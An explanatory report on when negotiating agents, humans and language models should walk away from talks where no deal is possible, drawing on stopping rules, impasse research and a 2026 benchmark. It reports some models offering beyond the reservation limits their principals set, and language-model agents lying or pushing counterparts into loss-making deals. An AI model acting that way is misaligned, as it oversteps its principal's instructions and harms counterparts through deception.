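The most common reason to continue despite the rule is to gain information. Suppose the buyer with a 31 per cent chance can ask a question that will reveal whether a deal exists, but can't close a deal in the same round. If the answer is yes, the next round will certainly bring a surplus of 2. Each round costs 0.4. The question earns nothing by itself, so a buyer following the rule wouldn't ask it. But asking costs 0.4 and gives a 31 per cent chance of a net gain of 1.6 in the next round, so the buyer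 should ask, for an overall value of just under 0.10.

The chance of closing may also rise as the deadline approaches. If the buyer has made no recent concession, a neutral seller of average urgency in the benchmark accepts an offer exactly at its limit about 30 per cent of the time in the first of ten rounds and about 62 per cent in the last. A buyer who treated the first figure as permanent would undervalue the later rounds, and would do so even more against a seller who follows a Boulware curve. A buyer with time to spare should look several rounds ahead, as the full equation does, although the accuracy of its answer depends on its model of the seller.

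The rule also assumes the buyer has already chosen its next offer. A higher offer is more likely to close the deal but leaves the buyer less surplus, so the buyer should find its best offer before deciding whether another round is worthwhile. An agent that compares the cost of a round with the value of a badly chosen offer will leave too early. The buyer's limit can also change. If the shop sells out, the limit rises from 100 to 106, and a seller who wouldn't take 100 may take 104. Adding new terms could also make a deal possible.

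Finally, the seller may respond to the buyer's stopping rule. A seller with a limit of 90 who imitates one with a limit of 108.7 risks losing a good deal if the buyer is known to leave when prospects look poor. This bluff is much safer against a buyer who never leaves. A stopping rule can therefore make the seller's concessions more trustworthy, but the two sides will miss some deals when a seller bluffs anyway.

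### How earlier negotiating software decided

Computer scientists were building negotiating agents long before language models, and some recognised the problem early. Faratin and colleagues developed their agents in a project on business processes at British Telecom, where preparing a quotation for a customer's network required the sales, design, legal and surveying departments to agree on prices and times. Their paper states that agents' ranges of acceptable terms may not overlap, that negotiation often involves finding out whether they do, and that the time spent should be reasonable in relation to the value of the agreement.

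The agents' decision rule was much simpler than this description of the problem:

1. If the agent's deadline has passed, reject.
2. If the other side's offer scores higher than the counter-offer the agent is about to send, accept.
3. Otherwise, send the counter-offer.

As with the hand-written rules described earlier, these agents keep to their own limits but never estimate the other side's. A buyer with a limit of 100 would bargain until its deadline whether the seller's limit was 101 or 1,000.

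One variant comes closer to weighing the value of staying. It recalculates the deadline during the talks, multiplying a time that the designer considers reasonable by the number of current partners and dividing by the average number of messages exchanged with each. Longer conversations therefore shorten the deadline: if the reasonable time is 60 minutes and an agent has four partners, the deadline is 30 minutes when conversations average eight messages and 20 minutes when they average twelve. But the formula doesn't distinguish between a conversation in which the prices are about to meet and one in which they have stalled, and as the deadline approaches, the agent concedes faster before it stops. The experiments varied the overlap between the two sides' price ranges from complete to almost none, so they didn't test cases with no overlap.

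Later research put more effort into deciding when to accept. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) catalogued the rules used by programs in the 2010 competition and by well-known agents from the literature. The most common was to accept an offer at least as good as the one the agent planned to make next. Other rules accepted any offer above a fixed score, or any offer at all after a certain time. One program's rules included accepting any offer once 92 per cent of the time had gone. The paper also proposed combined rules, including one that follows the most common rule until near the deadline, then also accepts an offer better than any received in a recent period equal in length to the time remaining.

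These rules rest on the premise that failing to agree is a mistake. In the model of Baarslag and colleagues, every possible agreement scores between 0 and 1 and running out of time scores 0, so any agreement is at least as good as no deal. Under that scoring, it makes sense to accept almost any terms late in the negotiation. But a buyer with a reservation price of 100 who followed the same rule would accept an ask of 109 near the deadline, breaching its reservation price. An agent needs a separate check against its own limit to use such a rule safely, and even then the rule gives it no basis for leaving early.

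Baarslag and Hindriks came very close to a rule for leaving. They treated acceptance as an optimal stopping problem, which asks when to stop waiting for something better. Their equation for the value of waiting includes a cost for each further bid, but they set that cost to zero for the rest of the paper. Against an opponent whose bids are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, an agent with one bid still to come should accept anything worth at least 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.625 with two bids to come and 0.98 with a hundred. With a cost of 0.1 per further bid, it would level off at about 0.55 however many bids remained, so the agent would settle much sooner. If the expected bids were poor enough, the value of waiting would fall below zero, and an agent that was free to leave would do so. Their agents could not leave, and "stopping" in this work means accepting, as it does in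 much of the field. *What to Bid and When to Stop* later applied the same mathematics to making concessions, and found that optimal bidding and optimal acceptance are mirror images.

Opponent modelling, the practice of learning the other side's preferences or strategy from its behaviour, could have supplied the missing estimate. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) surveyed a mature body of these techniques in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* and described their purpose as reaching better and earlier agreements. A buyer can use an estimate of the seller's limit to decide how far to push for a lower price. The buyer could also compare that estimate with its own limit and the cost of another round to decide when to give up.

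Albayaydh and Zhao say the decision functions of Faratin and colleagues directly inspired the structure of their bargaining protocol for language models. They measure success as the share of trials that reach agreement before the limit on turns or time. Like any plain deal rate, that measure would count a correct exit as a failure.

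## Can further talk create a deal where none existed?

A buyer who follows the stopping rule for a single price will sometimes leave a negotiation where a better idea could have led to a deal. The rule takes both reservation prices and the thing for sale as given, but negotiators can change all of these. An agent that concludes no deal is possible has usually shown only that none is possible on the present terms.

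### Adding a term

In the bicycle example, the buyer will pay at most $95 and the seller will accept no less than $105. Suppose the buyer needs the bicycle tomorrow, and fast delivery is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $4. With delivery included, the buyer would pay up to $110 and the seller would accept $109 or more, so a price of $109.50 leaves each of them 50 cents better off than with no deal. A new term creates a ZOPA if its value to one side exceeds its cost to the other by at least the infeasibility gap. Here the difference is $11 and the gap is $10. If delivery cost the seller $6, the seller's minimum would be $111 and there would still be no deal.

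People often find such terms when they exist. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008), 35 pairs of business students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, but the seller would need a job after a long sailing trip and the buyer needed managers. Twenty-four pairs reached a deal that stayed within the buyer's limit and included something besides the price, such as a job. In a second experiment, 39 per cent of pairs succeeded when the buyer was told to focus on their own role, and 76 per cent when the buyer was told to imagine what the seller was thinking. When the buyer was told to imagine the seller's feelings, 54 per cent succeeded, which was not reliably different from either of the other rates. But the exercise was designed to have a solution, so we can't tell from these rates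 how many real stalemates have one.

More talk doesn't help if it stays on price. In *Cogito, Ergo Contraho*, Choi (2025) had 57 pairs of students negotiate the sublease of a flat at a rent the subtenant couldn't afford. A deal on rent alone left the two sides 100 dollars worse off in total, while walking away cost nothing. Selling the parking space separately turned the loss into a gain of 80 dollars, as did including the tenant's textbooks in the deal, and doing both produced a gain of 260. All but one of the opening offers concerned only the price. Nearly every pair went on to mention the facts that pointed to the parking space, yet only 9 per cent used both solutions. Pairs that didn't sell the parking space separately lost 36 dollars on average, so they would have done better to walk away.

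### Trading across terms and betting on the future

If several terms are already under negotiation, each side can give way on those it cares about less, which negotiators call logrolling. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models for conversation, gives an example in which two agents divide three books, two balls and a hat. The first agent values each book and ball at 2 and the hat at 0. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. If the first takes the books, the second takes the hat and they take one ball each, both score 8. If each could get 7 elsewhere, the first agent would refuse an offer of two books and a ball, worth 6, even though the split that gives both agents 8 is still possible.

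Different beliefs about the future can also make a deal possible. Zhu and colleagues include a licensing exercise in which an inventor is much more confident of regulatory approval for an invention than a firm is. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 60 per cent and wants at least 50,000 dollars, while the firm puts it at 20 per cent and will pay at most 40,000. By their own estimates, a payment of 30,000 now and 40,000 more on approval is worth 54,000 to the inventor and costs the firm 38,000. They can't both be right about the odds, so such a deal may leave one side worse off than it expected.

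The French drug company Sanofi used such a payment to buy the American firm Genzyme. According to Pharmafile's *Sanofi ‘considering’ raising Genzyme offer*, Sanofi had refused to go above 69 dollars a share and disputed Genzyme's forecast that one drug could bring in 3.5 billion dollars a year. After almost nine months, they agreed on 74 dollars a share plus up to 14 more, depending partly on the drug's success, according to Chemistry World's *Sanofi-Aventis wins over Genzyme board with $1.5 billion increase*. The higher cash price may have mattered as much as the contingent payment. The contingent payment also led to another dispute. BioPharma Dive reports that Sanofi later agreed to pay 315 million dollars to settle claims that it had slowed the drug's development to avoid paying more.

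New parties can have the same effect as new terms. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, gives the example of a business whose future value is uncertain. Suppose its expected value is 100,000 dollars, the owner would take 90,000 to be rid of the risk, and a more cautious buyer would pay only 84,000. In Sebenius's model, if the buyer brings in an identical partner, the total discount for risk halves from 16,000 to 8,000, so the two would together pay 92,000, more than the owner's minimum. Sebenius also warns that adding issues or parties can shrink or destroy a ZOPA.

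### Why packages are harder to rule out

A seller who sincerely refuses 95 dollars for a bicycle would also refuse 94 and every lower price. Refusing a package of several terms rules out much less, because the seller might accept another package that is worse for them on one term and better on another. Eight terms with five options each make 390,625 packages. The agent has to estimate what the counterpart thinks of every option, and the term that would make a deal possible may be one that nobody has listed.

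An agent doesn't always have to check every package. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes a test in which agents negotiate job contracts and the value of each term doesn't depend on the others. When terms are independent in this way and the price can move freely, an agent can estimate the largest net gain from each untried term and add up the gains. If the gap is 10 and the total is at most 6, no combination of those terms will close it. A requirement that no payment can offset also settles whether a deal is possible, as in the Site Purchase exercise. In other cases, the agent can only judge whether the search is worth continuing.

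The same paper notes that tests of language-model bargaining commonly involve only a price. An agent in such a test can't offer delivery, so it has no reason to stay in the hope of finding new terms. A purchasing agent at a real company often can, and models differ in how well they find trades. In a job negotiation that Zhu and colleagues ran, pairs of GPT-5 agents captured 96 per cent of the possible joint surplus, pairs of business students 87 per cent and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80 per cent. Extra software that tracked the counterpart's preferences and planned each round raised the Claude pairs' share to 90 per cent. A deal was possible from the start, so the exercise measured how well agents improve deals, which may be easier than rescuing a failed negotiation.

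### When a limit moves

Even if price is the only term, further talk could make a deal possible. The buyer might learn that the bicycle has new brakes and decide it is worth 107. A deal could also become possible without further talk if the neighbour who would have paid the seller 105 buys a different bicycle. The seller might then accept 90, which would open a ZOPA between 90 and 95.

A buyer who is waiting for that kind of change can pause and ask the seller to get in touch if the neighbour drops out. If this has a 10 per cent chance of happening within a week, and the buyer would then expect to gain 2.50, the arrangement is worth 25 cents, less the cost of a message. Ten more rounds of haggling at 10 cents each would cost a dollar and leave the chance unchanged. Pausing is also better than leaving for good, as long as the buyer can still buy elsewhere. The condition should name an event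 and not a price, since a buyer who says "call me if you'd take 95" has revealed its limit.

American labour law takes a similar view of stalemates. A federal appeals court opinion published by Justia defines an impasse as the point where further discussion would be futile "as of that time". In *Charles D. Bonanno Linen Service, Inc. v. NLRB* (1982), the Supreme Court agreed with the National Labor Relations Board that an impasse did not entitle an employer to leave a group that was bargaining jointly with a union. The Board regards an impasse as a temporary deadlock that almost always ends through a change of mind or economic force. Talks resumed and produced an agreement, but a lawyer told the Court that nobody could tell in hindsight whether the deadlock would have ended if the employer had stayed. A later deal therefore doesn't prove that leaving was a mistake, because leaving may have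 helped produce the deal. Employers and unions also have fewer alternatives to each other than the buyer and seller of a bicycle, who may never speak again.

Sometimes the best way to change a limit is to talk to somebody else. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent with three potential buyers accepted $19 for a product that had cost it $18.75. It never approached the buyer with a budget of $40.11. If it had, it would have had good reason to refuse $19 and end its talks with the first buyer.

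### Leaving as a tactic

A negotiator can also announce an exit to win a concession. Suppose 70 of every 100 buyers can't afford the seller's lowest price, and all 70 say they are leaving. If half of the other 30 bluff by saying the same, 15 of the 85 who announce an exit could still pay, so an announcement lowers the chance that a deal is possible from 30 per cent to about 18. If all 30 bluff, the seller learns nothing from an announcement. A seller who responds to every announcement with a lower price encourages more bluffing.

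One side may also cause a deadlock on purpose, as the US Labor Board acknowledges. A ruling on OpenJurist sets out the principle that an American employer may change working conditions without the union's consent once good-faith bargaining has exhausted the prospects of agreement. This gives the employer a reason to provoke a deadlock.

A firm refusal is similarly hard to interpret. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyer agents against a seller designed to be stubborn. GPT-5.4 reached a deal in under 7 per cent of negotiations, while a much smaller model trained for bargaining reached one in 40 per cent. Persistence can evidently win a deal from a seller that seems immovable, but a deal rate alone doesn't show whether the seller had room to lower its price or sold at a loss.

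If a buyer starts to leave, a seller whose limit is 105 can offer the lowest price it will accept and let the buyer go if the answer is no. It then doesn't need to work out whether the buyer is bluffing. A buyer who means to leave can make a last offer close to its limit and ignore any token concession that follows. This makes the exit easier to believe, but it gives away surplus if a deal was possible after all.

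### When the counterpart accepts a loss

An agent may gain by staying even when it is certain that there is no ZOPA. If the buyer with a limit of 95 persuades the seller with a limit of 105 to take 94, the buyer gains 1 and the seller loses 11. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of ending this way, the buyer profits on average from any round that costs less than 5 cents. Some language models do get their counterparts to accept such losses. An agent that does this has kept to its own limit, so it would score well on a test that measures only its surplus.

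On one view, this is acceptable because an agent owes loyalty only to its principal. The seller is responsible for its own limit and may have reasons for selling that the buyer can't see. It also has an incentive to exaggerate its losses, so an agent that refused every deal its counterpart called a loss would be easy to exploit. The buyer in the three-buyer example offered 19 dollars, believing the seller wouldn't go below 20, and called the offer "fair and under your minimum". The seller still made a profit, so the buyer was wrong about the minimum.

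The opposing view is that an agent shouldn't profit from another's error. A seller that takes 94 because it urgently needs cash has changed its limit, but one that misread its instructions has not. When the seller is also software, the person who bears the loss never agreed to it. Firms also have a self-interested reason to avoid such deals. Each false agreement over this bicycle costs the two sides a combined 10, so a firm whose agents were equally likely to be buying or selling would lose an average of 5 each time.

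The two views conflict most sharply when the agent has strong evidence of a mistake. It could then ask the counterpart to confirm the price before accepting, and its principal would lose only the gains that depended on the mistake. Causing the mistake is harder to defend, though agents that do so may fare better in competition. In deals that benefited both sides, Zhu and colleagues found that agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to win a slightly larger share of the surplus. Training can also produce gains at the counterpart's expense, as happened when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer against an unchanging seller. A principal who doesn't want such gains has to rule them out in the agent's instructions.

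### A test for further talk

Talk can reduce what negotiators gain even when a deal exists. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language-model agents nearly always agreed, but took about three rounds where a rational benchmark needed one or one and a half. Their deals captured about 95 per cent of the possible surplus before losses from delay, but only about 66 per cent after them.

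Before starting another round, an agent can check whether anything has changed beyond someone repeating a price. A new term, a new fact or a change in either side's outside option would count. So would a real concession. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Webb Furniture Corporation*, the court reasoned that a union's partial concession should have alerted the employer that further meetings might produce others. If only the price is moving, the one-price stopping rule still applies.

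Anything new has to change the deal enough to close the gap. Negotiators also add issues to disguise a fight over price, according to teaching material from Nova SBE, a Portuguese business school. The buyer of the bicycle should leave if the seller repeats 105 in a friendlier tone, but should stay if the seller mentions that it could deliver tomorrow, and ask what that would cost.

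## Do people also keep bargaining when no deal is possible?

People do keep bargaining, and many accept a deal that leaves them worse off than walking away. Some students in Choi's sublease exercise made that mistake, although they could have left without penalty. Other people walk away from deals that would have helped them. Research on both errors is thin, because negotiation studies mostly measure how good the deals are and rarely examine talks that fail. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) counted 2,207 references in thirteen recent reviews of the field and found only 27 that dealt directly with impasses, meaning negotiations that end without agreement.

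### A property sale that should fail

The closest human equivalent to a no-deal episode comes from *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* (Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson, 2014). Negotiators fall into the agreement trap when they accept a deal worse than their outside option. In the study, people negotiated a property sale in which, much as in the Site Purchase exercise, the two sides' interests conflicted so badly that the best result was an impasse. Teams of two or three reached an impasse significantly more often than people negotiating alone. An earlier version of the paper, *The agreement bias in negotiation* (2010), reports that adding a single teammate was enough to produce this difference.

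The teams may have judged the situation better or just been tougher. Schweinsberg and colleagues report that teams reach more impasses in general, partly because groups reward members who act tough. When leaving is always the right choice in an exercise, good judgement and toughness both lead to leaving, so the results can't distinguish between them.

In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the party with the greater need to work out whether the two sides' interests were compatible gained most from having a teammate. Toughness alone would not obviously produce that pattern, so a second person probably helps negotiators recognise when no deal is possible. Cohen and Thompson (2011), in *When are Teams an Asset in Negotiations*, argue that a team's value depends on whether the sides are negotiating over several terms, where they can trade concessions, or are in a dispute where their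 interests are incompatible.

### Giving up money to avoid an impasse

People can also accept a poor deal when they can easily see that it is the worse option. Tuncel, Mislin and colleagues (2016) studied such choices in *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*. The team had originally assumed that people accept poor deals because they are unsure what an offer is worth or hope to gain from the relationship later, according to *Deal or No Deal* (2015), an article from SMU, the university of Robin Pinkley, one of the researchers. The experiments were set up so that neither reason applied.

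The Association for Psychological Science's *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No* describes an experiment in which 561 people played an online game with what they believed was an anonymous stranger. They chose between pairs of payments, such as 35 dollars for themselves and 40 for the stranger, or 40 for themselves and 36 for the stranger. The first option pays the chooser less and has a smaller total. People chose the worse option about 15 per cent of the time when it was labelled "Option A", and about 30 per cent of the time when it was labelled "Agreement" and the better option was labelled "Impasse".

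*Negotiation Mistakes*, an article from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports a larger effect in another of the experiments. Participants divided a fixed number of points nine times, each time choosing whether to take less or more than the other player. They took the smaller share 3.99 per cent of the time under neutral labels and 24.55 per cent of the time when the label was "Agreement".

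Some people chose the worse option even under neutral labels, perhaps from generosity or carelessness, so the effect of the labels is the difference between the two conditions, roughly 15 to 20 choices in every hundred. Most people still took the better option. Participants could see both payments and didn't have to estimate anybody's limit, so their errors resemble a failure to keep to one's own limit.

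Tuncel and colleagues also had MBA students bargain face to face, with course grades partly based on the results. In about 75 per cent of the pairs that agreed, one party accepted a deal that hurt both their economic interest and their grade. That figure isn't a rate of false agreement, because it leaves out pairs that walked away. The remaining quarter also suggests that some pairs could find terms that suited both, since every deal would have hurt at least one party if no ZOPA had existed.

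The researchers then tested whether people are drawn to agreement or repelled by impasse. Both motives played a part, but MBA students gave up money more readily to avoid an impasse than to reach an agreement. The Program on Negotiation suggests avoiding the words "agreement" and "impasse" during business talks. This is easy to try, but the experiments changed the labels on a choice between known payments. A negotiator leaving a real meeting without a deal will know that the talks have failed, whatever anyone calls the outcome.

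### What else might keep people talking

Many people treat agreement as a measure of success. In a 1999 survey that Schweinsberg and colleagues cite, respondents ranked "avoiding an impasse" as the second most important sign of a successful negotiation, after attempting to compromise. Pinkley complains that most dictionaries define negotiation as reaching agreement, whether or not the agreement is worth having.

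Reluctance to disappoint the other person may contribute. In the property exercise, people negotiating alone came across as more agreeable than teams, and deals were more likely when negotiators behaved agreeably. This is only a correlation, and people who already intend to agree may behave more pleasantly. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite other work in which rapport led negotiators to agree against their own interests. They also describe an experiment in which 67 per cent of pairs agreed when the buyer was told to copy the seller's body language, compared with 12.5 per cent when the buyer wasn't. Still, a wish to be liked can't fully explain the label effect, because it appeared among strangers who expected never to deal with each other again.

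Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. A buyer who has haggled for an hour may feel that leaving would waste the hour, although it is gone either way. This could well make people slow to leave long negotiations. But it can't explain the online results, because those participants had invested almost nothing before they chose. A direct test would have to present the same final offer after, say, two rounds and twenty, with negotiators knowing the same things about each other in both cases. Otherwise, buyers in the longer negotiation might stay because they had seen more signs of a coming concession, rather than because of the time they had invested.

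Time pressure is a doubtful explanation, because most of the evidence links it to more impasses. In an experiment by Ghosh (1996), negotiators exchanged offers by computer. When each offer took 45 seconds to arrive, 46 per cent of negotiations ended in impasse, compared with 14 per cent when offers arrived immediately. Schweinsberg and colleagues, who summarise the experiment in their review, suggest that pressure tires negotiators and gives them a reason to try again later or elsewhere.

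Some people keep talking to avoid a deal. Glozman and colleagues paid participants not to reach one, according to an account by the Program on Negotiation. These "false negotiators" prolonged the talks, rambled about unrelated issues, mentioned constraints on their ability to agree and finally sent in a representative with no authority. So a counterpart's willingness to keep talking is weak evidence that a ZOPA exists.

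### Walking away from a possible deal

Schweinsberg and colleagues call an impasse wanted if both sides see a benefit in it, forced if only one side does and imposes it on the other, and unwanted if neither does. When they surveyed people about their most recent failed negotiation, 17 per cent of the impasses were wanted, 39 per cent forced and 44 per cent unwanted.

These categories don't show whether a ZOPA existed. A seller might turn down a profitable price to look tough to future buyers, which would be a forced impasse inside a ZOPA. It also doesn't follow that 44 per cent of failed talks were missed deals, because the respondents knew their own limits but probably not their counterparts'. A buyer and seller who both badly wanted a deal could describe an impasse as unwanted even if no price was acceptable to both.

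The review divides the causes into the structure of the negotiation, the way the two sides treat each other, and errors in their thinking. The structure includes the means of communication. In one study, 50 per cent of email negotiations ended in impasse, compared with 30 per cent of face-to-face ones. How the sides treat each other also matters. In another study, people gave up money to punish angry counterparts who seemed selfish. Offering extra money can even make an impasse more likely. When researchers asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees to evaluate possible peace deals, offers of economic compensation for giving up a sacred value backfired because people felt insulted.

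The best-known error of thinking is judging fairness in one's own favour. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments in which they and their colleagues randomly assigned people to act as plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit. Both sides read the same case materials and predicted what a judge who had also read them would award. People's judgments of the case favoured their own role, and this bias caused impasses. Because the roles were random, the difference can't come from optimistic people choosing to be plaintiffs. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias arises because people evaluate the evidence selectively, and report that correcting this bias reduces impasses.

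They found a similar pattern among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Schweinsberg and colleagues explain that the unions compared their salary demands with pay in the best-paid districts, while the boards compared their offers with pay in lower-paid ones. Each side could then sincerely believe its own figure was the going rate.

Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* illustrates the result with poker chips. If one player thinks it unfair to give more than eight chips and the other thinks it unfair to accept fewer than twelve, they won't agree, even if both would gain from a deal at ten. Loewenstein says in the article that people will often take a loss rather than a payoff they consider unfair.

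Such a refusal may not be a mistake. If the second player would rather have nothing than ten chips, then twelve is that player's reservation price and no ZOPA exists. But if the player demands twelve because of a one-sided reading of the facts, they may accept less once someone points out what they have overlooked. The success of Babcock and Loewenstein's corrections suggests that at least some players would. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so an agent could learn more by asking why twelve is fair than by offering eleven.

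People miss deals even when they never meet or argue about fairness. In an online experiment on drug prices, *The impact of reimbursement negotiations on cost and availability of new pharmaceuticals*, researchers randomly matched offers from participants playing regulators with those from participants playing sellers. A deal was possible in 61 per cent of pairs, but 37 per cent of those pairs failed to trade, not far from the 44 per cent of possible deals missed in the standard sealed-bid game. The experiment can't show how many of those pairs would have reached a deal if they had talked.

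### People bargaining with a language model in 2023

An early study found little sign that people haggling with a language model were unable to stop. *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) reports 41 negotiations over a used car, held at a public event in central Europe and averaging about 8.4 minutes each. ChatGPT, running a 3.5-generation model, played the seller and opened at 45,000 dollars. Both sides had the price range for similar cars, 10,000 to 50,000 dollars, and the researchers told the buyers to get the lowest price they could.

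About 60 per cent of the talks ended in a deal. Participants broke off about 20 per cent, and in the remaining 20 per cent one side proposed ending without a deal and the other agreed. In later conversations with about half of the participants, some said they had left because the model would not concede any more. Others were satisfied with the current price but thought it could fall further. People commonly gave up after the model had said two or more times that it would go no lower.

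The model often said that continuing made no sense unless the buyer improved their offer, whereas people often announced that they were finished without asking for another offer. In one exchange, a buyer offered 12,000 dollars. The model made a final offer of 34,000 and asked for the buyer's best counter-offer. The buyer replied, "No thanks." From this reply, the seller can tell that 34,000 is too high, but not whether the buyer would have kept negotiating at 25,000.

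Leaving wasn't always final. One buyer came back after the model had wished them a nice day. The buyer offered 2,000 dollars up front and 100 a month for two years, and the model accepted this total of 4,400 dollars, although its previous price had been 40,000. Models have improved so much since then that the prices are mainly of historical interest. The study also can't show whether people left at the right time, because neither side had a reservation price. Nobody was buying a real car, and passers-by could watch the screens, which may have made some participants quicker to leave and others keener to show off.

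### From role-play to professional negotiation

In role-play, unlike in records of real negotiations, the researcher can set both sides' limits and therefore knows whether a deal was possible. Random assignment can also show that a label, a teammate or a role changed the outcome. It is much harder to learn from role-play how often professionals make the same errors, because the exercises encourage agreement. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched the text of more than 175 exercises and found 3,055 words suggesting agreement and 232 suggesting impasse. Students may also have to record their terms on a form that assumes a deal, in front of a professor who has urged them to get a very good deal.

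Many exercises also make agreement unusually easy. The reviewers put the bargaining zone at 72 to 100 per cent in some common exercises and at around 5 per cent in car purchases. People who rarely miss a deal in these exercises may miss many when the zone is narrow. Impasses are common outside the classroom, ending 55 per cent of 25 million eBay negotiations and 29 per cent of the most recent negotiations that people described in the reviewers' survey. We can't tell how many of those impasses were correct without knowing the parties' limits.

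Experience doesn't seem to remove the biases. Pinkley says executives in the experiments also chose to avoid impasse, although they were making the same artificial choices as everyone else. In a study of 468 students from twelve American law schools, Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among both students and practising lawyers.

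Real lawsuits provide evidence with much higher stakes. *More Than a Feelin'* (Knutson and colleagues, 2015) reports figures for cases that went to trial after one side turned down a settlement. Sixty-one per cent of the plaintiffs won less than the defendant had offered, and lost 43,100 dollars on average by refusing. Only 24 per cent of defendants would have done better to settle, but their average loss was 1.14 million dollars. The article's term for these outcomes, "decisional errors", is too strong for any single case. Leaving legal costs aside, a plaintiff with a 30 per cent chance of winning 200,000 dollars can sensibly refuse 50,000, because the trial is worth 60,000 on average, even though the plaintiff would end up worse off seven times in ten.

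Professionals often negotiate for somebody else, and Schweinsberg and colleagues report that hired representatives reach more impasses than people who bargain directly. One reason is that their fees come out of the joint surplus. Suppose the buyer of a bicycle would pay at most 115 dollars and the seller would accept no less than 105. If a representative charges 12 dollars for a completed sale, the fee exceeds the 10-dollar surplus and no price suits everyone. An impasse is then the right result, even though it looks like a failure of skill.

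## What do language-model agents do when no deal is possible?

Recent language-model agents almost never strike a deal when none is possible, a mistake that many people made in the experiments described above. But most keep making offers until the counterpart gives up, instead of leaving themselves, and a few offer more than their instructions allow.

The most detailed results come from a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026. Each of 13 models negotiated a single price between 0 and 100 in 1,800 episodes, and no deal was possible in 600 of them. The counterpart was a program that set its prices by fixed rules and used a language model only to put its moves into words. Most of the 13 models were among their developers' best at the time, though newer ones have since appeared.

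### Almost no false agreements, but many breaches

These models clearly don't close deals at any price. The 13 models made only one false agreement in 7,800 no-deal episodes. Qwen3.6-Plus made it, which gives that model a rate of 0.17 per cent over its 600 episodes. A model with no false agreements in 600 episodes could still have a true rate of up to about 0.5 per cent, which would matter to a company running millions of negotiations.

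Counting offers as well as completed deals reveals more failures. Qwen3.6-Plus breached its reservation price in 37 of its no-deal episodes, Grok 4.20 in 27, GLM-5.1 in 24, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 11 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro in one. Only one of these 100 episodes ended in a false agreement.

None of these five models breached its limit in any of the 1,200 episodes where a deal was possible, probably because the two sides usually settle before the agent gets close to its limit. In a no-deal episode, an agent that keeps conceding reaches its limit without a deal and must then either stop conceding or go past it. A benchmark with only feasible episodes would have found no breaches by any of the five models.

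The breaches don't seem to depend much on how the counterpart behaves. Zhang and colleagues used six types of counterpart, with 100 no-deal episodes for each. Depending on the type, Qwen3.6-Plus breached its limit in 3 to 10 per cent of episodes and Grok 4.20 in 3 to 7 per cent. Together, the five models breached their limits 24 times against a type that reacts strongly to the agent's recent offers and shows its stance in its language, 18 times against a deliberately hostile type that bargains hard and applies pressure, and 12 times against the least provocative type. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and they give no sign that hostility pushes agents past their limits.

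Seven models never breached their limits: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and the much older GPT-4o-mini. So an agent can always keep to its limit in this setting without special training, though some strong models sometimes breach theirs.

### Most agents wait for the counterpart to leave

The models differed far more in whether they ended hopeless talks themselves.

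| Model | No-deal episodes the agent ended | Episodes with a reservation breach, of 1,800 | Missed deals, of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7% | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5% | 0 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 0 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 15.0% | 37 | 21 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 16.0% | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.0% | 11 | 30 |
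| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 19.0% | 24 | 59 |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.3% | 27 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.7% | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0% | 0 | 574 |

Ten of the 13 models ended the talks in fewer than one in five episodes where no deal was possible. Claude Opus 4.6 captured the largest share of the surplus when a deal was possible, but it left least often when none was. Kimi K2.6 left about half the time and never breached its limit. Grok 4.20 left almost as often but breached its limit in 27 episodes.

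Claude Opus 4.7 ended 45 of its 600 no-deal episodes, and the counterpart walked away from the other 555. From the middle of an episode onwards, the simulated counterpart may leave after an offer beyond its limit. In a no-deal episode, every offer within the agent's own limit is beyond the counterpart's, so the counterpart usually leaves before the rounds run out, and almost no episodes reached the round limit. The benchmark therefore can't measure how long the agents would have continued against a counterpart that never left.

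Staying was not clearly a mistake, since the main test doesn't penalize extra rounds. But the instructions advise agents to reject when further bargaining is unlikely to produce an acceptable deal. An agent that stayed to the end may have correctly judged that waiting had no penalty, or it may have failed to notice that no deal was possible.

In an extension of the benchmark, seven models each played four sessions of 50 negotiations, starting with $100 and paying $8 per negotiation plus $1 per round. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $416 and Grok 4.20 with $110, although Grok had walked away much more readily in the main test. GPT-4o-mini finished with $21 and went bankrupt in two of its four sessions.

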